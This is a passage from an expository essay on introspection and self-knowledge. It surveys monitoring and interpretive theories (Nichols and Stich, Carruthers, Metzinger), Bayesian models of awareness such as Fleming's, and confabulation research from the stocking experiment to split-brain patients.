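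Nichols and Stich are fairly confident about a monitor for beliefs, but say they cannot describe one for perceptual states in any detail. Producing "I see rocks" from the experience of looking into a quarry takes more than copying a sentence into a frame. They still think some kind of monitoring is more plausible for perceptual states than a theory.

If self-awareness has its own mechanism, brain damage or illness could impair it while leaving the understanding of other people intact, or the reverse. In a companion paper, also called *Reading One's Own Mind*, Nichols and Stich suggest that this may happen in some cases of schizophrenia and autism. Uta Frith and Francesca Happé had proposed instead that autistic people may know as little about their own minds as about other people's.

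### Carruthers and the interpreter

The British philosopher Peter Carruthers argues in *How we know our own minds* (2009) that people interpret themselves with the same faculty they use to interpret others, often called mindreading. The faculty has more evidence in their own case because it can draw on their mental images and inner speech. In a short statement of the theory, the National Humanities Center's *Knowledge of our own thoughts is just as interpretive* (2011), Carruthers writes that additional sensory information of this kind is the only difference between knowing one's own thoughts and knowing someone else's.

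Take a woman who is about to leave the house. On his account, she comes to know what she is thinking in roughly these steps:

1. She sees a grey sky, pictures herself getting wet, and hears the word "umbrella" in her head. These experiences become available to many systems in her brain at once, including the mindreading faculty.
2. The faculty combines them with other information, such as the fact that she has stopped at the door and is looking at the coat stand.
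3. It produces an interpretation, perhaps that she has decided to take an umbrella.
4. She finds herself believing that she has decided this, with no sense of having interpreted anything.

The word "umbrella" could equally have expressed a worry, a question or a memory. In Carruthers's view, something has to determine which one it expressed, and the context usually does this so quickly that she never notices any ambiguity.

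Speed explains part of the last step, but Carruthers also thinks the faculty works on a built-in assumption that minds are transparent to themselves. The assumption is roughly that people are always right when they think they are, or are not, in a certain mental state. This would be a useful shortcut for understanding other people. If a friend says she wants tea, believing her is quicker than considering whether she has misinterpreted herself, and it rarely does any harm. Applied to oneself, the same assumption rules out the idea that one's judgment was an interpretation and might have been wrong.

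Carruthers concludes that the common belief in introspection is not evidence for it. If everyone interprets minds by assuming that people know their own thoughts directly, everyone will find it obvious that they do, whether or not it's true. His reasoning resembles Gopnik's, but it doesn't require a long period of practice or depend on the child studies. He argues that findings about child development can't decide between his view and its rivals. His main positive evidence is that adults often invent explanations of their own behaviour and believe them.

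Carruthers applies the theory to beliefs, desires, decisions and other attitudes, but allows that people have access to their perceptions and mental images without interpreting themselves. The theory requires this exception, because the faculty that does the interpreting starts from images and inner speech. He thinks that hardly any attitudes are ever conscious, and that there is no such thing as conscious agency.

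So Carruthers would say that the guest interprets their reason for choosing the red cup, but has access to the experience of red without interpretation. Although he is one of the strongest critics of introspection, his view of colours and pains is much closer to Kriegel's than his general conclusions might suggest. A fully inferential account of experience has to add that our access to these experiences is also inferential.

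Some people report thoughts that seem to come without words or images. Russell Hurlburt, who asks people to describe their experience when a beeper goes off at random, calls this "unsymbolized thinking". If the reports are accurate, people sometimes know what they are thinking with very little evidence to interpret. Carruthers replies that they may be swiftly interpreting their circumstances and images they have overlooked. That is possible, but it makes the theory hard to test with such reports, since any thought that seems to arrive without evidence can be attributed to evidence the person missed. Nichols and Stich's monitoring theory easily explains such thoughts, but its defenders have to explain why people are sometimes so badly wrong about what they think.

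### Metzinger on hidden processing

The German philosopher Thomas Metzinger offers a more general explanation in *Being No One* (2003). When someone sees a red cup, their brain goes through many stages of processing, and they are conscious only of the outcome. They have an experience of a cup, and nothing in the experience represents the stages that led to it. Metzinger calls a representation of this sort transparent because people look through it as they look through a clean window. They seem to be in contact with the cup itself. (This is a different use of the word from Carruthers's, who means by a transparent mind one that always knows what state it is in.)

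Transparency in Metzinger's sense comes in degrees. It is lower when a person can attend to earlier stages of the processing, or can otherwise tell that they are dealing with a representation. A lucid dreamer, for example, sees a street and knows that they are dreaming it. But most perception is highly transparent. Metzinger thinks this is because representing all the processing would take effort that the brain could use elsewhere, and would involve further processing that the brain would then have to represent as well.

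The window explains why the cup seems directly present, but Metzinger's idea has to apply a second time to explain why the *experience* does too. The guest may represent the cup as red and also represent themselves as seeing red. If they can't attend to whatever produced the second representation, they will seem to themselves to be in contact with their own experience, just as they do with the cup.

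The guest would be unaware of the hidden stages whether they amounted to an inference from evidence or were mere causal steps, as in Armstrong's scanner or Nichols and Stich's monitor. But failing to represent an inference is different from having the impression that there was none. People are unaware of what their liver is doing, for example, but it doesn't seem to them that the liver is doing nothing. Carruthers's built-in assumption could explain the impression, since it would lead people to treat their judgments about themselves as needing no evidence.

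### Pronin on trusting one's own introspection

Emily Pronin, the psychologist who introduced the phrase "introspection illusion", has studied how much weight people give to what they find through introspection. In experiments that she and Matthew Kugler published in 2007, people rated themselves and others and, as is usual, tended to rate themselves too favourably. The experimenters then described this kind of bias and asked how much it might have affected the ratings. People tended to think it had affected them less than it had affected others. They judged others by their actions, but when they judged themselves they searched their own thoughts for a biased motive and found none.

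Pronin and Kugler tested whether participants had ignored other people's thoughts only because they had no access to them. The researchers recorded people saying whatever came into their heads while considering whether they had been biased. The speakers generally persuaded themselves that they had not been. Other participants listened to the recordings, which gave them about as much access to another person's introspection as anyone can have, but remained unconvinced.

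The listeners had a point, because a bias can affect a judgment without producing any thought that the person could notice. Failing to find such a thought is therefore poor evidence of fairness. The speakers may have reported their thoughts accurately and still have drawn the wrong conclusion. The experiments show that people trust introspection too much as a guide to the causes of their judgments. They don't show that people were mistaken about their thoughts or had inferred them.

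It is also reasonable to treat the two cases somewhat differently, since a listener has only the speaker's description of their thoughts, which might be incomplete or insincere. But the speakers were far more confident than this difference could justify, and their confidence was easy to reduce. In another of the experiments, people who had first read an article about unconscious influences on behaviour no longer claimed to be less biased than their peers. Their thoughts presumably felt as immediate to them as before, though Pronin and Kugler did not ask about this.

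## Models that treat awareness as an inference

Some neuroscientists model awareness of a sight as the result of an inference. This goes further than Carruthers, who does not say that people infer their experience of red. The models start from a theory of perception that expresses Helmholtz's idea mathematically.

### Perception as Bayesian inference

Suppose someone glimpses a blurred object with a handle and a barrel. In a bathroom they will probably see a hairdryer, and in a workshop a drill. Deane (2021), in *Consciousness in active inference*, uses this example to show how context affects perception. Bayesian theories explain it with three quantities. The prior, P(s), is the probability of some state of the world before any signal arrives. The likelihood, P(o|s), is the probability of the signal if the world is in that state. The posterior, P(s|o), is the probability of the state given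 the signal. Bayes's rule connects them:

P(s|o) ∝ P(o|s) × P(s)

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". The posterior for each possible state is its likelihood times its prior, scaled so that the posteriors add up to 1. Suppose a blurred outline has a probability of 0.6 if the object is a drill and 0.4 if it is a hairdryer, and the object is in a bathroom, where nine out of ten such objects are hairdryers. The products are 0.06 for the drill and 0.36 for the hairdryer, so the posterior for a hairdryer is about 0.86, even though the outline looks more like a drill. In a workshop where nine out of ten such objects are drills, the posterior for a drill is about 0.93.

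Reliable signals should also count for more. Theorists measure reliability as precision, which is the inverse of a signal's variance. Suppose one depth cue puts a cup 50 centimetres away, another puts it at 60, and the first is four times as precise. With no other information, the best estimate is 52 centimetres. Deane reports that people who judge depth from two cues combine them almost optimally.

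A brain could hardly list every possible cause of a signal and do these sums for each. Predictive coding is a proposal about how it could reach roughly the same answer:

1. Higher levels of the visual system hold hypotheses, such as "apple" and "orange", and use them to predict activity at lower levels.
2. Lower levels compare the prediction with the incoming signal and pass up the difference, called the prediction error.
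3. Higher levels revise the hypotheses to reduce the error, with more weight on errors from precise signals.
4. The cycle repeats until one hypothesis accounts for the signal well enough.

*Bayesian theories of consciousness* (Rorot, 2021) describes how the theory explains binocular rivalry. When one eye receives a picture of a house and the other a picture of a face, people see the house for a while, then the face, then the house again. The brain assumes that a house and a face cannot occupy the same place, so it settles on one hypothesis. That leaves the other eye's signal unexplained, and the remaining error eventually makes it switch to the other hypothesis, which leaves the first eye's signal unexplained.

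Rorot warns against concluding from such models that brains literally carry out the calculations. A mechanism could behave as if it followed Bayes's rule without containing anything that works as a prior, and Hering could have accepted the same equations as a description of an inborn mechanism. The models' hypotheses are also about houses, faces and hairdryers, not about anyone's experience of them.

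### Fleming's model

The neuroscientist Stephen Fleming extended the theory from objects to awareness in *Awareness as inference in a higher-order state space* (2020). He wanted to explain how people decide whether to say "I am aware of X". A system that contains information only about an apple can answer questions about the apple, but it has nothing to consult if someone asks whether it is aware of the apple. (Fleming takes this point from the neuroscientist Michael Graziano.) He therefore adds a level above the perceptual hypotheses. The model has three parts:

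- **X** is a sensory sample, meaning the strength of the incoming signals at one moment.
- **W** is the content. It can be any of the things a person might see, w₁ to w_N, or w₀ for nothing.
- **A** is the awareness state, which is either "present" or "absent".

The model describes how samples arise. If A is "present", one of the contents occurs and produces a sample. If A is "absent", the content is w₀ and the sample is only noise. Inference works backwards from the sample:

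P(A|X) ∝ P(A) Σ P(W|A) P(X|W)

The Σ adds up the terms to its right over all the contents. For "present", the calculation multiplies the prior probability that something is there by how well the sample fits each possible content, weighted by how likely that content is and summed. The result can favour "present" even when it leaves unclear what is there.

"Present" covers a vast number of contents, while "absent" covers almost none, because failing to see a circle is much like failing to see a square. *Diversity of omission responses to visual images across brain-wide regions* gives this some indirect support. Its analysis of activity in visual cortex identified the images before and after a gap in a sequence, but not the image missing from the gap.

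The asymmetry affects how much a decision changes the system's beliefs. Suppose there are 100 equally likely contents and an even chance that nothing is there. Becoming certain of "nothing" raises the probability of w₀ from 1/2 to 1, a gain of one bit of information. Becoming certain of one particular content raises its probability from 1/200 to 1, a gain of about 7.6 bits. In the awareness state, either answer gains one bit.

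Fleming uses this difference to explain "global ignition", a surge of activity in parietal and prefrontal cortex that often accompanies reports of seeing something. According to global workspace theory, a sight becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts information about it widely, and the surge reflects that broadcast. Fleming suggests that the surge instead reflects a large revision of beliefs about content. When people decide that nothing was there, he expects the prefrontal cortex to take part in the decision, whereas workspace theory, as he reads it, predicts that this region will stay inactive.

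### A worked example

In one example, a screen shows faint stripes tilted right, faint stripes tilted left, or only noise. The sample has two numbers, one for left tilt and one for right tilt. Right-tilted stripes produce [0.5, 1.5] on average, left-tilted stripes [1.5, 0.5], and noise alone [0.5, 0.5]. Each number has a variance of 1 around its average. Stripes are present half the time, and the two tilts are equally common.

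Now suppose the sample is [0, 1]. Its likelihood under each possibility is proportional to e^(−d²/2), where d is its distance from the average for that possibility. The squared distance is 0.5 for right-tilted stripes, 2.5 for left-tilted stripes and 0.5 for noise, so the relative likelihoods are 0.779, 0.287 and 0.779. The likelihood of the sample under "present" is the average of the two figures for stripes, 0.533. The posterior probability of "present" is then 0.533 ÷ (0.533 + 0.779), or about 0.41, so the answer is "unseen". But if stripes are there, the probability that they tilt right is 0.779 ÷ (0.779 + 0.287), or about 0.73. Someone who has to guess the tilt should therefore say "right", and will do better than chance.

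| Sample [left, right] | Probability of "present" | Probability of right tilt, if present | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| [0, 1] | 0.41 | 0.73 | Unseen |
| [1, 2] | 0.65 | 0.73 | Seen |
| [0.5, 2.5] | 0.72 | 0.88 | Seen |

With these averages, the odds of right tilt versus left depend only on the difference between the two signals, while the odds of "present" rise with the strength of either signal. So [0, 1] and [1, 2] give the same probability of right tilt but different answers about whether anything was seen. Experimenters who study awareness try to create this situation, in which people perform equally well but differ in what they say they saw.

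The answer also depends on expectations. If a cue made stripes three times as likely as noise, the probability of "present" for the sample [0, 1] would rise from 0.41 to 0.67, and the answer would change to "seen". The probability of right tilt would stay at 0.73. So the model's conclusion depends on both evidence and a background assumption, as the conclusion of an inference should.

Fleming describes another kind of background assumption. Two people sit in a dark room, one with their eyes open and one with their eyes shut, and both are told there may have been a faint flash. Suppose the activity in their early visual areas is identical. The person with closed eyes can be sure they saw nothing, because they know no useful signal could have reached them. Fleming suggests adding beliefs about precision to the model to account for this.

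### Blindsight

People with blindsight usually have damage to the primary visual cortex, at the back of the brain. They report seeing little or nothing in part of their visual field, but when they have to guess what is there, they do better than chance. The sample [0, 1] gives a similar result.

The similarity is less impressive than it looks, because anyone who makes the best possible use of weak signals will sometimes judge that nothing is there and still guess well. Guessing well after answering "unseen" is therefore not enough to show that perception was unconscious. *Unconscious Perception of Vernier Offsets* uses simulated ideal Bayesian observers to estimate how people would have performed if they had consciously experienced the relevant features, and compares this estimate with their actual performance.

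Confidence is a better test. *Towards full-stack functionalist theories of consciousness* (2026) discusses a man with blindsight who guessed about stimuli in his normal and blind fields. After each guess, he could bet money that he was right or take a 50:50 coin flip. In one comparison, he was right more often in the blind field, but his bets tracked his accuracy less well there (0.25, compared with 0.45 in the normal field).

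A weak signal alone wouldn't produce this result in Fleming's model. The samples [0, 1] and [0, 0.2] both lead to "unseen", but the probability of right tilt is 0.73 for the first and 0.55 for the second. A person with access to these probabilities would know when to bet, and blindsight seems to involve some loss of that access.

Fleming predicts that disabling the awareness state could leave a person's guesses intact and produce "a type of blindsight". He expects to find that state in prefrontal and parietal cortex, though, and the familiar cases of blindsight follow damage elsewhere, so they don't directly confirm his prediction. Fleming also warns that damage to a single frontal area might have no effect, because other areas could do the same job. This is plausible, but it makes the prediction harder to refute.

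### Tests of the model

In *A Hierarchical Structure for Perceptual Awareness in the Human Brain*, Dijkstra, Warrington and colleagues (2023) tested whether people have separate expectations about presence and content. Before each trial, participants saw a coloured shape. Its shape indicated whether a picture was likely to appear, and its colour indicated whether the picture was more likely to be a face or a house. A yellow circle, for example, meant that a picture probably wouldn't appear, but that if one did, it would probably be a house.

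The 36 participants responded more slowly when either expectation was wrong, and the researchers found no sign that either kind of surprise changed the effect of the other. Twenty-seven of them then saw the same displays in a brain scanner without having to report anything. Activity patterns in early visual cortex reflected wrong expectations about content, while patterns in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, low in the middle of the frontal lobe, reflected wrong expectations about presence.

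The slower responses mainly show that people had learned the cues. The scans are better evidence for two levels, and since participants didn't have to report anything, the prefrontal activity was not simply part of making a report. But the cues concerned whether a picture would appear on the screen, so the activity may have reflected surprise about what was on the screen rather than about the participants' own awareness.

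In *Identifying content-invariant neural signatures of perceptual vividness* (2024), Barnett, Andersen and colleagues came closer to measuring awareness. They reanalysed recordings from 17 people who saw a square or a diamond for a thirtieth of a second and rated their awareness of it, from "no experience" to "clear experience". A program trained to identify the ratings from brain activity when people saw squares could also identify them when people saw diamonds, with no detectable loss of accuracy. Neighbouring ratings had similar patterns of brain activity. Brain scans from another experiment, which used pictures of animals and objects, also showed patterns that tracked visibility regardless of the picture.

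We would expect this if the brain has a single scale from absent to present that applies to any content. But attention could produce a similar pattern, because it can also vary in strength regardless of what the person is looking at. Barnett and colleagues found no sign of the ratings in brain activity before the shapes appeared. That makes general alertness an unlikely explanation, but each shape could still have drawn more or less attention once it appeared. The researchers also unexpectedly found the code in visual cortex.

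Barnett and Fleming (2026), in *Distinct neural representations of perceptual and numerical absence in the human brain*, studied how the brain registers that nothing is there. They recorded brain activity in 29 people who were trying to detect stripes in noise, and controlled for the contrast of the stripes so that any difference would reflect the person's answer and not the picture. From about 0.2 to 0.8 seconds after the display, they could distinguish "absent" answers from "present" ones in the recordings. The numeral "0" and an empty set of dots shared a pattern of activity, but the pattern for "absent" answers was different, so the brain apparently does not use one general code for "nothing".

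This result fits Fleming's model but is a weak test of it, because a signal that occurred only when people thought they saw stripes would also separate the two kinds of answer. Recordings from single neurons are better evidence that brains actively represent absence. Barnett and Fleming cite prefrontal neurons in monkeys that fire before the animal reports seeing nothing, and similar neurons in carrion crows. These findings count against the idea that the prefrontal cortex stays inactive during such decisions. However, Fleming already knew of the monkey results when he proposed the model, so the model did not predict them.

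Another problem for workspace theory comes from *Brain Representation in Conscious and Unconscious Vision*, which reports that frontal and parietal areas also represent content that people are not conscious of. This suggests that the function of these areas is not to broadcast conscious content. The finding doesn't by itself favour Fleming's model, in which the awareness state carries no content.

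### Experience as the inference itself

Fleming describes his aim as modest, and models the reports people make. Others claim that experience itself is a product of inference, or even identical to it. Laukkonen, Friston and Chandaria (2025), in *A beautiful loop*, propose three conditions for consciousness:

- **A world model.** The brain simulates a world, which determines what the person can know about or act on.
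- **Competition.** Possible interpretations compete to enter the model. The winners are those that fit together and reduce uncertainty over the long run.
- **A loop.** The brain feeds the resulting model back through the whole system that produced it. The model therefore comes to contain the information that it exists.

In the interview *Consciousness Catching Its Own Tail*, Laukkonen says of the brain's current model of reality, "That is your conscious experience". On this view, when the guest sees a red cup, the experience is the part of the winning model that represents a red cup. The guest does not first have an experience and then infer what it is like.

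Laukkonen thinks all three conditions are falsifiable but the loop is hardest to test. He points out that communication between brain regions breaks down under anaesthetics, and when experienced meditators enter a state in which they seem to lose consciousness. But we would expect this on any theory in which consciousness requires information to spread widely through the brain, including workspace theory. To support the loop in particular, researchers would have to disrupt the feedback while leaving other communication intact.

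The theory also draws on what its authors found in meditation. Laukkonen is open about this and cautious about such sources. In his experiments, he has given people artificial feelings of insight that made irrelevant claims seem true.

The theory treats experience as entirely a matter of inference, but it may still be compatible with direct awareness. The inferences that compete in the guest's brain are mostly about the world. Their conclusion is that there is a red cup, and having that conclusion in the right form *is* having the experience. So far, the theory doesn't require the guest to infer anything about the experience. The loop does add some knowledge of the model, but this addition resembles Kriegel's idea that every experience includes an awareness of itself. A defender of direct awareness could treat the loop as an account of how the brain produces that awareness.

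An inferentialist could reply that the loop works through what Laukkonen and colleagues call a "hyper-model", which tracks how much weight each level of the system gives its signals. If the brain has to estimate those weights, then its knowledge of its own model is also based on evidence. This interpretation is reasonable, but it requires more than the claim that experience is an inferred model of the world.

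### From the model to the conclusion

Defenders of direct awareness can accept that Fleming's model is correct and that people report seeing something when an inference like the one it describes favours "present". They still have at least two ways to resist the conclusion that people are aware of their experiences by inference.

Defenders of direct awareness can say that it comes before the inference and feeds into it. A guest might be directly aware of a faint reddish something and still have to decide whether it counts as seeing red. The sample X would then include information from the experience, and the inference would determine only how to classify or report it. The equations don't determine whether X is conscious, and Fleming explicitly leaves aside whether people can have experiences they can't report.

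They can also say that direct awareness comes after the inference. The inference would then explain how the guest came to have the experience, but not how the guest knows about it.

Fleming also considers a stronger reading of the model, on which awareness and reports of awareness depend on shared mechanisms. Inference about the higher state would then be necessary for awareness, though he says it may not be sufficient. This makes it harder to argue that direct awareness comes before the inference. Direct awareness could still come after it, since a process can be necessary for producing an experience without being the person's evidence for it.

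To reach their conclusion, inferentialists need the further premise that a person's awareness of an experience is just a state that the brain infers, with no other awareness of the experience either before the inference or as a result of it. The model's success does not establish this premise.

They also have to show that A concerns the person's own seeing. *How brains build higher order representations of uncertainty* (2025) defines higher-order representations as those about the brain's own representations or processing. But the mathematics would be the same if A meant "there are stripes on the screen" rather than "I see stripes". Fleming notes that people remain aware of seeing nothing even when the answer is "absent". Fleming and a co-author have since distinguished awareness of an absence from an absence of awareness, because someone who sees that a screen is blank is in a very different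 state from someone who isn't aware of the screen.

*Inference About Absence as a Window Into the Mental Self-Model* gives some reason to think that A involves the self. If we notice no stripes, we can conclude that there are none only if we assume that we would have noticed them, and that assumption is about our own perception. But the paper recommends studying such judgments because they don't depend on introspective awareness. People could use a model of their own eyesight to judge what is on a screen without learning anything about their experience.

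One could test the extra premise by changing people's expectations while keeping the sensory signal the same. In the worked example, a cue changed the answer for [0, 1] from "unseen" to "seen". If a real participant responded this way, the cue might have changed the experience itself, the participant's awareness of an unchanged experience, or only their willingness to say "seen". Inferentialists need the second explanation to be correct. The model has no separate variable for experience, so it cannot be used to tell which explanation is correct.

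Errors about imagined things raise the same difficulty. *Confidence ratings do not distinguish imagination from reality* found that people more often report a pattern as present while imagining it. They are wrong about what is on the screen, but they may be correctly and directly aware of a visual experience and wrong only about whether it came from their eyes or their imagination.

In 2025 Templeton World Charity Foundation's *How ETHOS* described an experiment, then in preparation, that would use hypnosis to test whether a higher-order state can misrepresent what the visual system is signalling. In Fleming's example, researchers might hypnotise someone to think that a red apple is green and look for changes in the brain. If the person sincerely reported green while their visual cortex still signalled red, some higher-order theorists would conclude that the person was experiencing green.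 A defender of acquaintance could agree, and add that the person was directly aware of that experience.

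## Invented explanations of one's own behaviour

Carruthers's main evidence that people interpret themselves is that they often explain their own behaviour wrongly and believe the explanation. Psychologists call a sincere explanation confabulation when it isn't based on what it claims to describe. The person usually notices nothing odd. Many of the best-known examples come from *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977), which reviewed earlier research and added several small experiments.

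### The stockings and other cases

In one of these experiments, 52 passers-by took part in what looked like a consumer survey. Each looked at four pairs of nylon stockings arranged from left to right, said which pair was of the best quality, and explained why. The pairs were identical, yet people chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost. Nobody mentioned position. When the interviewer asked whether it might have affected their choice, virtually everyone denied it, usually with a worried glance. (The researchers found the effect by accident, while trying without success to manipulate how the garments smelled.)

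In another experiment, 81 students memorised pairs of words such as "ocean–moon" and later did tasks such as naming a detergent. Learning the pairs raised the average frequency of the expected answers, such as "Tide", from 10% to 20%. The students could still remember nearly all the pairs, but almost never mentioned them when explaining their answers. Instead, they gave reasons such as that their mother used Tide or that they liked the box.

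People also named influences that had made no difference. Students read an extract from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunk woman accidentally lets her baby drown. Leaving out a description of the baby's messy crib had no detectable effect on how moving they found the extract. But 86% of those who read the description said it had increased the impact, and those who hadn't read it predicted it would have.

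People made both kinds of mistake in an older experiment by the psychologist Norman Maier. In 1931 he hung two cords from a ceiling, too far apart for anyone to hold one and reach the other, and asked people to tie them together. When they got stuck, he casually set one cord swinging. Within 45 seconds, they had typically tied a weight to a cord and swung it like a pendulum. Fewer than a third mentioned his hint, even after persistent questioning. Some had earlier watched him twirl a weight on a cord, which he had found to be no help. This group all said that the twirling had helped and denied that the swinging cord had.

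### Participants and observers

Nisbett and Wilson think people answer such questions by judging what cause would be plausible. Suppose a guest says they enjoyed a party because they liked the people there. The guest may simply have considered why people in general enjoy parties, and then checked that the people they most dislike weren't there.

If this is right, outsiders who share the guest's ideas about parties should give the same explanation. Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested this prediction with a long job application from a woman who wanted to be a counsellor at a crisis centre. They varied five details: whether the application described her as attractive, whether it mentioned an excellent academic record, whether she had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk, whether she had been in a serious car accident, and whether the participant expected to meet her. Participants judged how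 likeable, sympathetic, intelligent and flexible she was, and said how each detail had affected each judgment. Observers, who never saw the application, predicted these effects from a brief description of each detail. Nisbett and Bellows calculated the actual effects by comparing the judgments of participants who read different versions.

The table gives the correlations. A correlation of 1 means two sets of figures rise and fall together perfectly, 0 means no relation, and a negative number means one tends to rise as the other falls.

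| Judgment | Participants' reports and observers' predictions | Participants' reports and actual effects |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| Liking | 0.89 | −0.31 |
| Sympathy | 0.84 | 0.14 |
| Flexibility | 0.77 | 0.11 |

Participants were right about what had affected their judgments of intelligence, but the observers did just as well, with a correlation of 0.98. A good academic record is commonly seen as a sign of intelligence. For the other judgments, participants were no better than guessing, and the observers made much the same mistakes. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that an accurate report is evidence of introspection only if it is more accurate than an observer's.

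This is better evidence of inference than the stockings study. Someone who gives a wrong reason might have introspected badly, but if people who had nothing to introspect give the same wrong reasons, both groups are more likely to be relying on a shared theory. But each correlation covers only five details, so the three low figures are very imprecise. Each participant also read only one version of the application, so the experimenters could measure average effects but not the effect on any one person. A woman who said that the spilled coffee made her like the applicant more could have been right about herself even if the average effect was different. Critics later reanalysed the study and concluded that its participants did have some access to their mental processes.

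### What Nisbett and Wilson claimed

Their thesis is that people have "little or no direct introspective access to higher order cognitive processes", such as those behind judgments, choices and solutions to problems. They accept that people have access to many of the contents of their minds, including what they are attending to and what sensations they are having, and that people know their own emotions, evaluations and plans better than an observer does. So a shopper could know that they preferred the last pair of stockings, and even that it felt smoother, without knowing what produced the preference. In the case of the guest with the red cup, the thesis applies to the reason for the choice, not to the experience of red.

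The line between contents and processes is not entirely clear. An acquaintance of the two psychologists, asked how he had remembered his mother's maiden name, replied that he had first thought of his uncle's surname, which was the same. They count this thought as an intermediate result, not part of the process. But someone who can report all the intermediate results knows a good deal about how they reached the answer. If every step people can report counts as content, it is true by definition that they can't report processes.

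Nisbett and Wilson don't claim that people are usually wrong about their reasons. If a stranger walks up to someone, hits them and leaves, the victim will dislike the stranger and correctly say why. In general, they expect people to be right when the real cause is noticeable and plausible and there are few other plausible candidates, but they don't think this accuracy comes from introspection.

They also try to explain why people feel directly aware of the causes of their behaviour. Judging what is plausible "may have felt like introspection" to the participants, and they suggest that people feel most certain when there are few possible causes and one of them is obvious. This could be tested by checking whether people are very confident about an obvious cause that had no influence.

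### The interpreter

It is hard to be sure what caused someone to choose a pair of stockings. Experiments with split-brain patients largely avoid this difficulty. Surgeons treated these patients for severe epilepsy by cutting the corpus callosum, the main bundle of nerve fibres between the two halves of the brain. Whatever appears to the left of the point a patient is looking at goes to the right hemisphere, which in most people cannot produce speech. An experimenter can therefore give information to the right hemisphere and ask for an explanation that has to come from the left.

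The neuroscientist Michael Gazzaniga describes the most famous case in *The Split Brain Revisited* (Scientific American, 1998). He and Joseph LeDoux showed a patient two pictures at once, a chicken's claw on the right and a snow scene on the left, then asked him to point to related pictures. With his right hand, which the left hemisphere controls, he chose a chicken. With his left hand he chose a shovel, which went with the snow. When they asked him to explain, he immediately began, "Oh, that's simple", according to *Divergent hemispheric reasoning strategies*. He said the chicken went with the claw and the shovel was for cleaning out the chicken shed.

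*A little history goes a long way* (LeDoux, Michel and Lau, 2020) describes another test of the same patient, P.S., who could read with both hemispheres but speak only with the left. When the experimenters showed the words "stand up" to his right hemisphere, he stood. They asked him why, and he said, "Oh, I needed to stretch."

Gazzaniga calls the process behind such answers the interpreter. He places it in the left hemisphere and thinks it constantly looks for explanations, even where there are none. As evidence, he cites a game in which people guess whether a light will appear at the top or bottom of a screen. It appears at the top 80% of the time, in random order, so anyone who always guesses "top" will be right 80% of the time. People look for a pattern instead and are right only 68% of the time, the expected score for guessing "top" on a random 80% of turns (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68).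 According to Gazzaniga, the right hemisphere keeps choosing the top.

The experimenters chose the command and the snow scene, so they had strong grounds for saying why P.S. stood up and why he pointed to a shovel. They also had good reason to think this information had not reached the hemisphere that controlled his speech. P.S. still answered readily both times, and he doesn't seem to have felt he was guessing.

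It is less certain how much this reveals about other people. Gazzaniga himself warns that "even extrapolating between people can be dangerous". The first three patients he studied turned out to be unusual, because most people's right hemispheres can't handle even simple language. An experiment with written commands needs a patient like P.S., whose right hemisphere can read them. Another patient, J.W., learned 13 years after the operation to speak about what his right hemisphere had seen.

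The separation between the hemispheres is also less complete than textbooks often suggest. De Haan, Corballis and colleagues (2020) point out in *Split-Brain* that the research rests on a small group of patients, whose operations differed. Split-brain patients can report the presence and location of something anywhere in their field of view. When early patients said they saw nothing on the left, they may have meant that they couldn't identify what was there. So P.S. may have known there had been a second picture when he explained the shovel. That would make his confidence more surprising, since he could have said he hadn't made the picture out.

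A more basic problem is that the surgery cut the main route the information would normally have taken, which is intact in most people. *Reason and less* compares these patients with an employer who prefers an attractive candidate and sincerely cites the candidate's qualifications, but suggests that the two cases may differ more than they resemble each other. The split-brain cases show that a person can explain an action fluently without access to its cause, but not how often people with undivided brains do this.

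### Objections to the stocking experiment

Newell and Shanks (2014), in *Unconscious influences on decision making*, argue that Nisbett and Wilson asked people about the wrong thing in the stocking experiment. People chose the rightmost pair most often, but perhaps because they examined the pairs from left to right and favoured the last one. Nisbett and Wilson had suggested something similar, that shoppers habitually hold off on choosing the first things they see. Position would then have mattered only because it determined the order in which people examined the pairs, and those who denied that it had influenced them would have been right in a sense. But a shopper who knew that they had favoured the last pair they examined could have said so, and Nisbett and Wilson record no such answer.

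There is also a statistical problem. With four identical pairs, about a quarter of people would choose the rightmost even if position had no effect. Some of those who denied its influence were therefore probably correct, and there is no way to tell which. Nisbett and Wilson acknowledge other weaknesses. People may have denied the effect to avoid looking foolish, or may have named another cause that really was more important. The researchers had also chosen situations in which they expected people to be wrong, so their failure rate can't be taken as typical. (They add, rather disarmingly, that their own predictions about what would influence people were no better than the participants' reports.)

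The philosophical article *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that sceptics expect the wrong thing of introspection, which should tell us about the process of deciding, not the psychological causes of that process. A shopper might be well aware of comparing the stockings and coming to prefer one pair, while knowing nothing about what caused that preference. This defence is reasonable but concedes a lot, because people who explain a choice usually mean to say what led to it.

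Sher and Winkielman (2014) reply that Newell and Shanks understate the evidence for unconscious influences. *Better tests of consciousness are needed* adds that people may know what influenced a decision even though that knowledge was not conscious, and played no part, when they made it. For example, someone could choose the last pair without thinking about it and work out the reason only when the interviewer asks.

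### A hundred choices

In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how well people know their own reasons. They ran five studies with 1,144 people in the United States. In three of the studies, each participant made 100 choices, each between two options described in a table of nine attributes. Two of these studies used imaginary homes, with attributes such as size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic, and the third used real films. Afterwards, participants rated how much they had cared about each attribute.

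The researchers then worked out from the choices how much each attribute had really mattered. In the standard model, a person gives each attribute a weight and adds up the results:

value of an option = Σ (weight of attribute × option's score on it)

Suppose someone gives size a weight of 0.75 and the kitchen a weight of 0.20, and ignores everything else. A large home with a poor kitchen, scoring 0.8 for size and 0.1 for the kitchen, has a value of 0.62. A smaller home with a fine kitchen, scoring 0.5 and 0.9, has a value of about 0.56, so this person should choose the large one. Many different weights would lead to that same choice, but observing a hundred choices narrows them down considerably.

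Earlier studies had assumed that everyone chooses in this way. Morris and colleagues found that only about 40% of their participants did. The others took shortcuts, such as going by a single attribute, treating all the attributes they cared about as equally important, or counting which option was better on each attribute but ignoring by how much. The researchers therefore looked for both the method and the weights that best fitted each person's choices.

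The average correlation between the weights people reported and the weights that fitted their choices was 0.80 in the first study of homes, 0.86 in the second and 0.57 for films. About half the people choosing homes had used only one attribute, and they could get a perfect score just by naming it. Without such people, the averages were still 0.75, 0.82 and 0.52. Participants knew less about their method, with between 35% and 47% describing all their shortcuts correctly, compared with about 17% expected by chance.

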